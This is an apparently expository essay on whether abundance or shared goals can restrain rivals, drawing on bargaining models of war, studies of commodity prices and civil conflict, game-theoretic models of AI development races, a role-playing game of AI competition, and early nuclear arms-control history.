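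In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He therefore relies heavily on defence. He expects advanced AI to design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, and to help inspectors detect threats without exposing legitimate secrets. This targets the security problem, but it is unclear whether defenders would gain more from AI than attackers. Drexler calls it a truism that advanced AI, properly positioned, can thwart anything, yet an attacker with similar AI would be trying to thwart the defence.

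### Peace with full armouries

Two powers may never fight and still spend heavily on weapons, because weapons affect the terms of peace. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, each side first chooses how much to arm, and then the two try to agree on how to divide the goods. If they fail, they fight, and the war destroys some of the goods, so both prefer to settle. But if they settle by dividing the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, each arms exactly as much as it would for war.

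Drexler's point about diminishing returns matters less here than it did for the gamble. As long as a side prefers more goods to fewer, it will choose the level of arms that brings it the most goods, even if the last of them add little satisfaction. But plenty can make the incentive to arm very weak. If each side gets 1 unit of goods when both arm at the equilibrium level, a side that cuts its arms by four fifths while its rival doesn't will get 0.47. Its satisfaction, measured as x/(1 + x) for x units of goods, will fall from 0.50 to 0.32. If everything is a hundred times more plentiful, its goods will fall from 100 to 47 but its satisfaction only from 0.99 to 0.98. A small drawback to arming that goods can't make up for, such as a risk of accidents, might then persuade both sides to hold back.

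The rule for settling disputes also affects how much rivals arm. Suppose each side gets what it could expect from a war, plus half of what the two save by avoiding it. Each then spends a third of its resources on arms if a war would destroy half the goods, but only an eleventh if it would destroy nine tenths, because threatening such a war does little to improve one's share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report related work in which rules that give less weight to threats lead to less arming. They conclude that norms against threats can save resources even when no higher authority enforces them.

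The cost of staying armed can be a reason to fight. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the costs of peace among four reasons why fully rational parties might go to war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this as a two-period contest. A war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner need not arm in the second. If military advantage is fairly decisive (m = 1) and leaders value the two periods equally, war is the better choice when it would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. That threshold is lower if leaders care less about the future.

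In this model, expecting abundance has the same effect as caring more about the future. If second-period resources are a thousand times larger, then by the same calculation, war is the better choice even when it would destroy nearly a third of everything, because the winner gets a rich future with no rival. This assumes that leaders always value having more goods and that no new challenger appears. If their wants could be satisfied, the even chance of losing everything would outweigh the savings on arms, and Drexler's conclusion would hold.

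### Bargains that rivals can't rely on

Since war wastes resources whoever wins, there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. The same reasoning works for $100,000, so scarcity alone can't explain why rivals fail to reach a deal. Fearon argues that rational states fail mainly because each knows things the other doesn't, or because neither can trust the other to keep its side of the bargain.

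States have private information about their weapons, their plans and their willingness to fight, and they have reason to exaggerate their strength in order to get better terms. If each side in Fearon's example is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Abundance might help by leaving rivals less to win, because they could then misjudge each other more badly and still find a deal. In the example, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 per cent. If the prize were worth only $50 and fighting still cost each side $20, the limit would be 180 per cent. Cheaper wars, which some writers expect from nanofactories, would lower the limit.

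Having more goods does less to solve commitment problems, in which a state will later have good reason to break a bargain. Suppose a stronger state, A, and a rising state, B, share $100 a year for two years. A war this year would cost each of them $20 and give the winner the money for both years. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth $140 to it. Next year B will be much stronger, and A would have only a 10 per cent chance. Both would prefer a peaceful deal in which A gets $100 this year and $50 next year. But next year A will be too weak to gain from fighting, so B will have no reason to hand over the $50. A attacks because it can count on only $100 from peace, which is less than the $140 it expects from war. It would still attack if all the sums, including the cost of war, were a thousand times larger.

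Critics have questioned both explanations. Jonathan Kirshner argued in 2000 that war is so complicated that experts with the same information can disagree about who would win, so sharing secrets might not be enough to prevent it. Fearon accepts that this happens but treats it as a limit on people's reasoning, which a strictly rational account leaves out. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in "Known Unknowns" (2014) that big shifts in power often come from decisions to arm. If a rival can see a weapons programme early, its threat to attack may deter the programme, so preventive wars are most likely when the rival is unsure whether the other state is arming. If they are right, inspection is more valuable, but states whose laboratories are hard to monitor remain at risk of attack.

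*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states that expect one of them to build superintelligence. It claims that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk that a state will attack before its rival succeeds. The danger would be serious if the winner could disarm everyone else, because its rivals would then have no way to hold it to earlier promises, even a sincere offer of a generous share of the coming wealth.

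### Caring who gets more

The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states worry about how much their partners gain from cooperation as well as how much they gain themselves. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose a deal brings one state 4 and its partner 6. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 to the first state. If k is 3, the deal is worth −2 and the state refuses, even though it would gain 4. Multiplying both gains by a thousand lowers that value to −2,000. On this view, increasing the total doesn't make an unequal deal easier to accept, although states would accept an equal deal of any size.

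Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are many states. A country that cooperates may fall slightly behind one partner but move ahead of every country that stayed out. This is less reassuring in a technology race with only two serious contenders, because neither can make up for falling behind the other by gaining on someone else.

Robert Powell, writing the same year, asked why states should care about relative gains. In his model, they care only about their own welfare, but a partner that gains more from cooperation can later use its advantage to attack them. If a state could fight without heavy losses, war is a real option, so unequal gains are dangerous and cooperation is hard. The same states can accept unequal gains if war would do them too much damage. Powell's answer is persuasive because it explains why Canada can tolerate American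 wealth while India watches Chinese wealth with more concern. It also supports Drexler's view that another country's resources are threatening only if it can use them against you.

Other prizes are positional by nature. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in "Social Limits to Growth" (1976) that growth can give everyone more food and clothing but can't give everyone a top job or an uncrowded view. As people get richer, they compete harder for the goods that growth can't multiply. Plenty might increase spending on arms in the same way. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model of a contest over a fixed prize, each side spends a quarter of what the prize is worth to it when m equals 1. If plenty makes ordinary goods half as valuable, the prize becomes worth twice as many of them, and each side spends twice as many fighting for it.

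A common objection to Hirsch is that people can be admired for different things, so one person's success need not be another's failure. The political scientists Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko make a similar point about states, and interpret Gorbachev's foreign policy partly as an attempt to win prestige for the Soviet Union through new ideas about peace. Drexler adds that abundance could let the rich stay proportionally richer while everyone lived very well, though he accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. These replies work reasonably well for prestige but are much weaker for military superiority, because a state can't make up for being vulnerable to attack by excelling at something else.

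### Coffee and oil

Some kinds of wealth encourage violence more than others. In "Workers, Warriors, and Criminals" (2011), Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó model an economy with two industries, one that relies mainly on workers and one that relies mainly on capital such as machines, wells or mines. People can work in either industry or use their labour to steal from both. When the price of the labour-intensive product rises, wages rise and fewer people turn to violence. When the price of the capital-intensive product rises, there is more to steal relative to what people can earn by working, so more people turn to violence. An economic boom can therefore reduce or increase conflict, depending on whether it mainly benefits workers or owners of capital.

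Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas tested this idea on Colombia's civil war in "Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict" (2013). Using records of violence in 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, they compared places that produced coffee or oil with places that did not. Coffee production needs many more workers than oil production. Coffee prices fell by 68 per cent between 1997 and 2003. Dube and Vargas estimate that in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with others, this led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more casualties. Workers' wages also fell most where coffee was most important.

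Oil had the opposite effect. As its price rose between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality. Local governments there had more oil revenue, and armed groups kidnapped more politicians, which suggests the groups were after the money. Colombia has little influence over world oil prices, so the war is unlikely to explain the pattern. Colombia does influence coffee prices, so Dube and Vargas used exports from other producers to isolate price changes that came from abroad.

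Other studies suggest that Colombia is not a special case, although the results vary. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman (2014) found little evidence across countries that changes in export prices start new civil wars. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin (2021) combined 46 natural experiments and found no average effect of commodity prices on conflict. But when they separated the commodities, they found that higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict and higher oil prices increased it.

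### What civil wars reveal about rival states

The coffee result probably applies only weakly to great powers. A Colombian farmworker who lost his wages might join an armed group, but governments can conscript soldiers, pay them from taxes, or replace them with machines, so high wages at home would do little to restrain a rich state. Great powers also have to consider which side will hold a decisive weapon in ten years, which guerrillas rarely do.

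The oil result has a closer parallel between states. Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner found in "The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars" (2015) that conflict between neighbouring countries was more likely when one had oil near the border, where the other could seize it more easily, than when the oil was further away. This fits the extended contest model, because the security of a country's wealth mattered as well as the amount. However, Emily Meierding argues in "The Oil Wars Myth" (2020) that countries very rarely fight major wars to grab oil, because invaders face damaged wells, hostile populations and foreign pressure. The two findings are compatible, because many of the conflicts in data like the 2015 paper's are much smaller than major wars.

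A technology that produced great wealth with few workers would be more like oil than coffee. In Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model, such a technology would increase the wealth available to seize more than it raised wages. Machines that a rival could copy would be less tempting to seize than an oilfield. But if the wealth depended on a few large data centres or power stations, rivals would have a reason to capture them, or to destroy them to keep the other side from getting ahead.

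## What do models of technology races predict?

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, a side's weapons threaten only its rival. A side that rushes to finish a new technology may also endanger itself and everyone else, because it spends less time on testing. Models of technology races include this danger, so researchers can use them to work out how much a common goal would have to change the rivals' aims to slow them down.

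### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman produced the best-known of these models at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), they imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They say the same reasoning applies to other technologies that greatly reward whoever develops them first.

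Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Skipping precautions gains a team little if µ is large, because differences in capability usually decide the race, but it can easily change who wins if µ is small.

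A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds as long as nobody causes a disaster. When e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams choose the same level of safety, s, without knowing their own capability or each other's, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to the rival, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With n teams, the level is µ/(ne).

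If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a probability of about s − Δ of succeeding safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so if the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. When two enemies are evenly matched, Δ is 0 and they take no precautions.

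In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut corners more than strong ones do, and the safety level is c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
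| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and at this value of µ extra teams increase it. Teams that know nothing are the safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. When ability matters much more, teams are safer if they know only their own capability than if they know everyone's. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, two teams run a 3 per cent risk if they know only their own capability and a 10 per cent risk if they know both. Adding three teams lowers the 3 per cent risk to about 1 per cent, because the best of five is rarely weak enough to need to cut corners.

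Low enmity between teams doesn't always remove the danger. If two teams know only their own capability and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is still one in three as enmity approaches zero. Each team fears that if it took slightly more care, a weaker and less careful rival would win. This result depends on the assumption that the team with even the slightest lead always wins, which would be true of few real races.

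### What a common goal would have to lower

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A merger would also reduce the number of teams. As an example of a common aim, suppose two countries both want AI mainly to cure diseases. If each expects to get the cures whichever one succeeds, enmity is low in their model and neither country has much reason to skimp on safety.

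But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that enmity, e, can be high either because two states are already rivals or because the technology would let the winner threaten the loser's security. They suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A shared venture might make two rivals friendlier, as Sherif's joint tasks did with the boys, but it would do much less to reduce each rival's fear of what the other could do to it after winning.

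The model also leaves out the case most favourable to restraint, in which a team thinks a disaster far worse than defeat even at full enmity. A disaster has a value of 0 in the model, and a rival's success is never worth less than 0, so a team at full enmity is indifferent between losing the race and a disaster that harms everyone. A government that thought human extinction far worse than defeat would be more careful than any such team.

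### A race with a disaster in it

A simple game allows a disaster to be much worse than defeat. Suppose a state that races alone gains 10 and the other side loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. A disaster costs each side 100. Its chance is q if one side races and p if both do, and there is no danger if both hold back. With these invented numbers, A's payoffs are:

| Gain or loss from a lead | q | p | Both hold back | Only A races | Only B races | Both race |
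|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 0 | 5 | −15 | −10 |
| 10 | 15% | 20% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| 10 | 15% | 30% | 0 | −5 | −25 | −30 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 0 | −3 | −7 | −10 |

In the first row, A does better by racing, whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, A should hold back if B holds back and race if B races, which makes it a trust dilemma. In the third, racing is so dangerous that A should hold back even if B races.

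The last row has the same dangers as the first, but a common goal has reduced the value of a lead from 10 to 2, perhaps because each side expects the other to share most of the benefits. Holding back is now best whatever the rival does. If the goal reduced that value only to 6, racing would still be better in every case. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams adjust their safety gradually, so any fall in enmity helps a little. A government making a single choice between racing and restraint, however, might not respond until the goal had removed more than half of what it stood to gain.

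If its rival holds back, A should too if the expected harm from racing alone, 100q, exceeds the value of a lead. If its rival races, A should still hold back if the harm it would add by joining in, 100(p − q), exceeds that value. This second condition doesn't depend on the total danger. If one racer brings a 60 per cent chance of disaster and two bring 65 per cent, A expects to lose 70 by holding back while B races and 65 by joining in, so it joins in. Barrett and Dannenberg's students behaved similarly when disaster was certain but nobody's own contribution made much difference.

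The danger a second racer adds depends on the technology. If only the first side to finish can cause a disaster, a second racer adds risk mainly by making its rival hurry. If every test is dangerous, two programmes may be nearly twice as dangerous as one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of an anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed more than 100 people. They also find that states take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each state then controls only part of the risk.

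### When the two sides see different odds

Rivals may disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if one side races and 10 per cent if both do, while B puts it at 15 and 20 per cent. A lead is worth 10 to each. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it expects A to race, so it races too. B then expects to lose 20 and would have preferred mutual restraint. If B instead put the chance of disaster with both racing at 30 per cent, it would hold back and A would race alone.

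Restraint can fail even if the two sides agree about the danger. Suppose both believe in the higher chances, 15 and 20 per cent, but B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A believes in the lower ones. B should hold back only if it thinks A is more likely than not to hold back. Since B thinks A will probably race, B races, and A also races if it expects this. Even if scientists from the two countries agree privately about the danger, that might not prevent a race unless each government also learns what the other believes.

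A common goal could partly offset this disagreement. If it reduced the value of a lead to 2, both A and B would hold back, even with A's optimistic estimate. But the goal must be strong enough that the less worried side holds back, and that side usually has less interest in a joint programme to avert disaster.

### Does self-interest already favour restraint?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the great powers have reason to hold back from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, even if they care only about themselves. They think a race requires two assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

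If the first country to build a powerful enough AI could disarm everyone else, its rivals would have good reason to attack its data centres before the AI was finished. Securing the project against spies would make such an attack more likely, because rivals could no longer keep up by stealing its results. The AI would also have to improve very quickly to give anyone a decisive lead, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they learned to control it, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

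Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival's chance of cooperating is greater than one in nine.

Their own example of why a state might race anyway is much less encouraging. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the AI, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Adding the risk of war or of a coup at home would lower that figure, but the argument depends heavily on how large those risks are.

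Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion partly by questioning the decisive advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task.) They think a leader would struggle to stay far enough ahead, because rivals can copy its methods, steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4 and mutual restraint gives each side 3. After allowing for these difficulties and the dangers of racing, they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. If both race, each gets 1, and a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.

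They are right that racing is no longer strictly better in every case. But a state that holds back still gains nothing by it when its rival does the same, and loses a point when its rival races. The slightest doubt about the rival's restraint would therefore lead it to race. Mutual restraint needs to be worth at least slightly more than racing while the rival holds back, and they expect cooperation to bring further benefits. They also note that a state can influence its rival's choice, because racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they wrote that no true race had begun, citing modest government investment and the free movement of researchers between countries.

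The two arguments are hard to combine. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, there is less to win by racing. But rivals would also have less reason to go to war over AI, which weakens Katzke and Futerman's case about the danger of racing.

### A threshold for a moratorium

In a preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate when a moratorium is in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses runs no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be much greater than 1. The parameter σ represents uncertainty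 about whether the more capable state will win.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The second threshold is high because joining a race adds little danger. A lone racer wins about 82 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12 per cent. If both race, it rises to 15 per cent.

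Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers both thresholds, so a common goal would help here too. Greater uncertainty also helps, since speed is then less likely to decide who wins.

When one state is ahead, it can be the only one willing to pause. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". If a leader slows down to reassure its rival, the rival might therefore take the opportunity to race.

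The 15 per cent figure is a weak point because it comes partly from surveys in which AI researchers judged the overall danger, not how much of it a pause would remove. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them saw at least a one in ten chance of a disaster as bad as extinction. If the risk from racing were only 5 per cent, the first threshold in the top row would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

This model also assumes that after both states pause, one of them still wins and its AI is perfectly safe. Katzke and Futerman instead have in mind an agreement under which neither state builds superintelligence at all. A government that fears defeat more than anything else would find their version more attractive, because it removes the chance of losing. But the government would also have to trust the agreement for much longer.

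Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as people worry more about losing control of AI. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters, and early government agreements and institutes. But their thresholds depend on how a government weighs catastrophe against defeat, and polls are weak evidence of that.

### When safer technology makes people race

Making a technology safer can lead rivals to use it sooner. Suppose two states are in the trust dilemma above, with chances of disaster of 15 and 20 per cent, and both are holding back. Engineers then reduce these chances to 5 and 10 per cent. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Each choice is safer than before, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 10 per cent. If both states had already been racing, the same improvement would have halved their risk.

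*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds this effect in a model in which states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use the technology or wait to understand it better, and it can choose between a powerful version and a safer, weaker one. Some safety improvements increase the total risk because they tempt states to use versions they would not otherwise have used. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always help.

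When rivals are less hostile, safety research has to achieve more before it reduces the overall risk. It takes a larger safety improvement to tempt them into using a dangerous version, so a wider range of modest improvements can do harm. Safety research is still worth doing, especially if rivals are already using the most dangerous version. But if only a common goal keeps them from using it, they might also need to agree in advance on how safe it must be before they use it.

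Stafford and colleagues also find that close races aren't always the most dangerous. A laggard with little chance of winning, or only moderate enmity, tends to wait, so the danger increases if it catches up. A capable laggard that strongly fears defeat gambles while it is behind, and the danger decreases if it catches up. Higher enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

### What rivals should know about each other

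Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their model, a state's chance of beating its rival depends on its lead in score multiplied by a number, m. A lead of 0.1 gives it a 55 per cent chance when m is 2 and a 73 per cent chance when m is 10. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest lead wins, which is equivalent to making m infinite.

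Two states that learn each other's capabilities may compete less hard if they find they are far apart, but they may cut corners to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation with high enmity, open information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Openness would therefore help most early in the research, when luck matters a great deal. It could do harm near the end, when both sides know what remains to be done and a few weeks might decide the race.

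The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is one of their examples of dangerous secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by claiming that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans, who had 40, had learned that the Soviets had only four. If they had known earlier, they might have built missiles more slowly. The case fits the model only loosely, because it is more about how many weapons a state built than how carefully it tested them.

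Verification is meant to show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which is different from knowing how capable the rival is. It can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game with chances of 5 and 10 per cent, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gains 5 if nobody notices but loses 10 if its rival finds out in time to race as well. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off on average once the chance of early detection is greater than one in three. In a trust dilemma, inspections can work without punishment, since they only have to convince each side that the other is holding back.

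Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning to argue that imperfect inspections would be enough for an agreement on superintelligence. They accept that governments often refuse inspections because inspectors may see too much, and that an agreement covering all AI would probably fail for this reason. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian work. It is doubtful that the project would be easy to tell apart if superintelligence grows out of the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to find.

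Inspectors may also reveal how close the two sides are. If a small lead would be decisive, learning this could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The safest inspections would confirm that a rival was keeping to the limits while revealing as little as possible about how quickly it could exceed them.

### Races played out around a table

Formal models leave out bluffing, elections and quarrels between governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions, held between September 2020 and July 2024, of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. Small teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Each turn represents two years, in which the teams negotiate, do research, spy on each other and make policy. Dice decide many of the results,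 including whether the most advanced AI is safe.

Races developed in most games. Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own research. Teams usually formed national blocs, and several often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, much as Katzke and Futerman expect. Teams rarely agreed to slow development or carry it out jointly, and when they did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually broke the agreement.

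Good outcomes in the games almost always required coordination. The three people who ran the games, who also co-wrote the paper, came to think that an agreement should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would lower enmity by making defeat less frightening, even if the rivals did not like each other or share a goal. But it would not solve Fearon's commitment problem.

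These sessions are weak evidence about what governments would do. The facilitators had designed the game themselves, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to, and many players were already interested in its dangers. This makes their racing more striking, although reckless players risked only losing a game.

The rules probably encouraged cheating too. After the players signed a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. The more effort players had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. The game can't show whether verification works, because its designers assumed that it does.

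## Can the danger of the technology itself restrain the race?

The players of Intelligence Rising could lose only a game, but some real governments have competed for eighty years over weapons they knew could destroy them.

Unlike an asteroid or an epidemic, which threatens rivals however they treat each other, a dangerous technology threatens them because they are building it. A state that stops may help its rival win. Each state can also hope to master the technology first, and so avoid the danger while still gaining the advantage it offers.

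Unlike a natural threat, the danger from a new technology is completely under the rivals' control, because a weapon that nobody builds can't harm anyone. But they may not know how dangerous a weapon is until they have built it, and by then much of the race is over.

### A plan to own the atom

The Americans who first planned for the control of atomic energy expected an arms race. In March 1946, a committee under senior State Department official Dean Acheson and a board of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, published a report largely shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail because a government could run a uranium plant for electricity and later switch it to bombs. An inspector who found such a plant would have to guess what the government intended.

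The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries would keep only safer activities, such as small research reactors. Any government that enriched uranium on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever reason it gave, so inspectors would only have to find the plant. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the other countries would be warned and would still have plants on theirs.

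President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead". He kept the international authority but added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power be able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system was working.

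### Why each side refused

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

Each side had good reasons to refuse the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners and given up building its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. It would also have lost its veto in a body where most members usually sided with the United States. Even if the Americans had kept every promise, their engineers would still have known how to build a bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed the only atomic weapons in the world in return for a promise from a closed country. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away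 its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Whichever side moved first would have had no way to hold the other to its part, which is the commitment problem that Fearon describes.

Neither government behaved as if it expected an agreement. Stalin had ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. A more generous American offer might have done better, but Stalin's early start suggests that it would still have been unlikely to succeed.

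### "Can the Russians do it?"

The United States had a clearer chance to hold back with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, Oppenheimer and the other scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against an urgent effort to build it. They feared that it could become a weapon of genocide. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested asking all countries to promise not to develop it. A country that broke the promise would have to test the bomb, and others could detect the test. The United States would have plenty of atomic bombs to retaliate with, so it would risk little by waiting.

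Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he decided to go ahead with an American one, and announced the decision on 31 January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, with about 700 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

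Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident, doubted that American restraint would have changed anything. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government would have taken it for a trick or stupidity, and pressed on either way. He was writing decades later, and nobody put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to the Soviet Union. But if Sakharov was right, even a perfect understanding of the danger would not have been enough, because each side also had to believe that the other would act on that understanding.

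### After Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. One of Khrushchev's most important messages took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, the "hotline". Leaders first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

The nuclear test ban that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 did not cover underground tests, because outsiders could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans had asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government would allow no more than three. The United States carried out about two thirds of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing the ban.

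The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and those that had them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Kennedy had worried in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. Today there are nine, and the treaty is probably one reason, along with American and Soviet guarantees to their allies. But it required very little of the United States and the Soviet Union, the two main rivals. Both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and both kept building their own. By 1986 they had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

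### Was it fear, parity or verification?

Three things could explain why the superpowers agreed to as much as they did. They were frightened, they became roughly equal in strength, and they found ways to check on each other. The agreements compare as follows:

| Agreement | What it limited | How others could check | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples and other instruments outside the country | Tests underground |
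| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear powers | Inspectors in countries without the bomb | Building by existing nuclear powers |
| First missile limits, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Putting more warheads on each missile |

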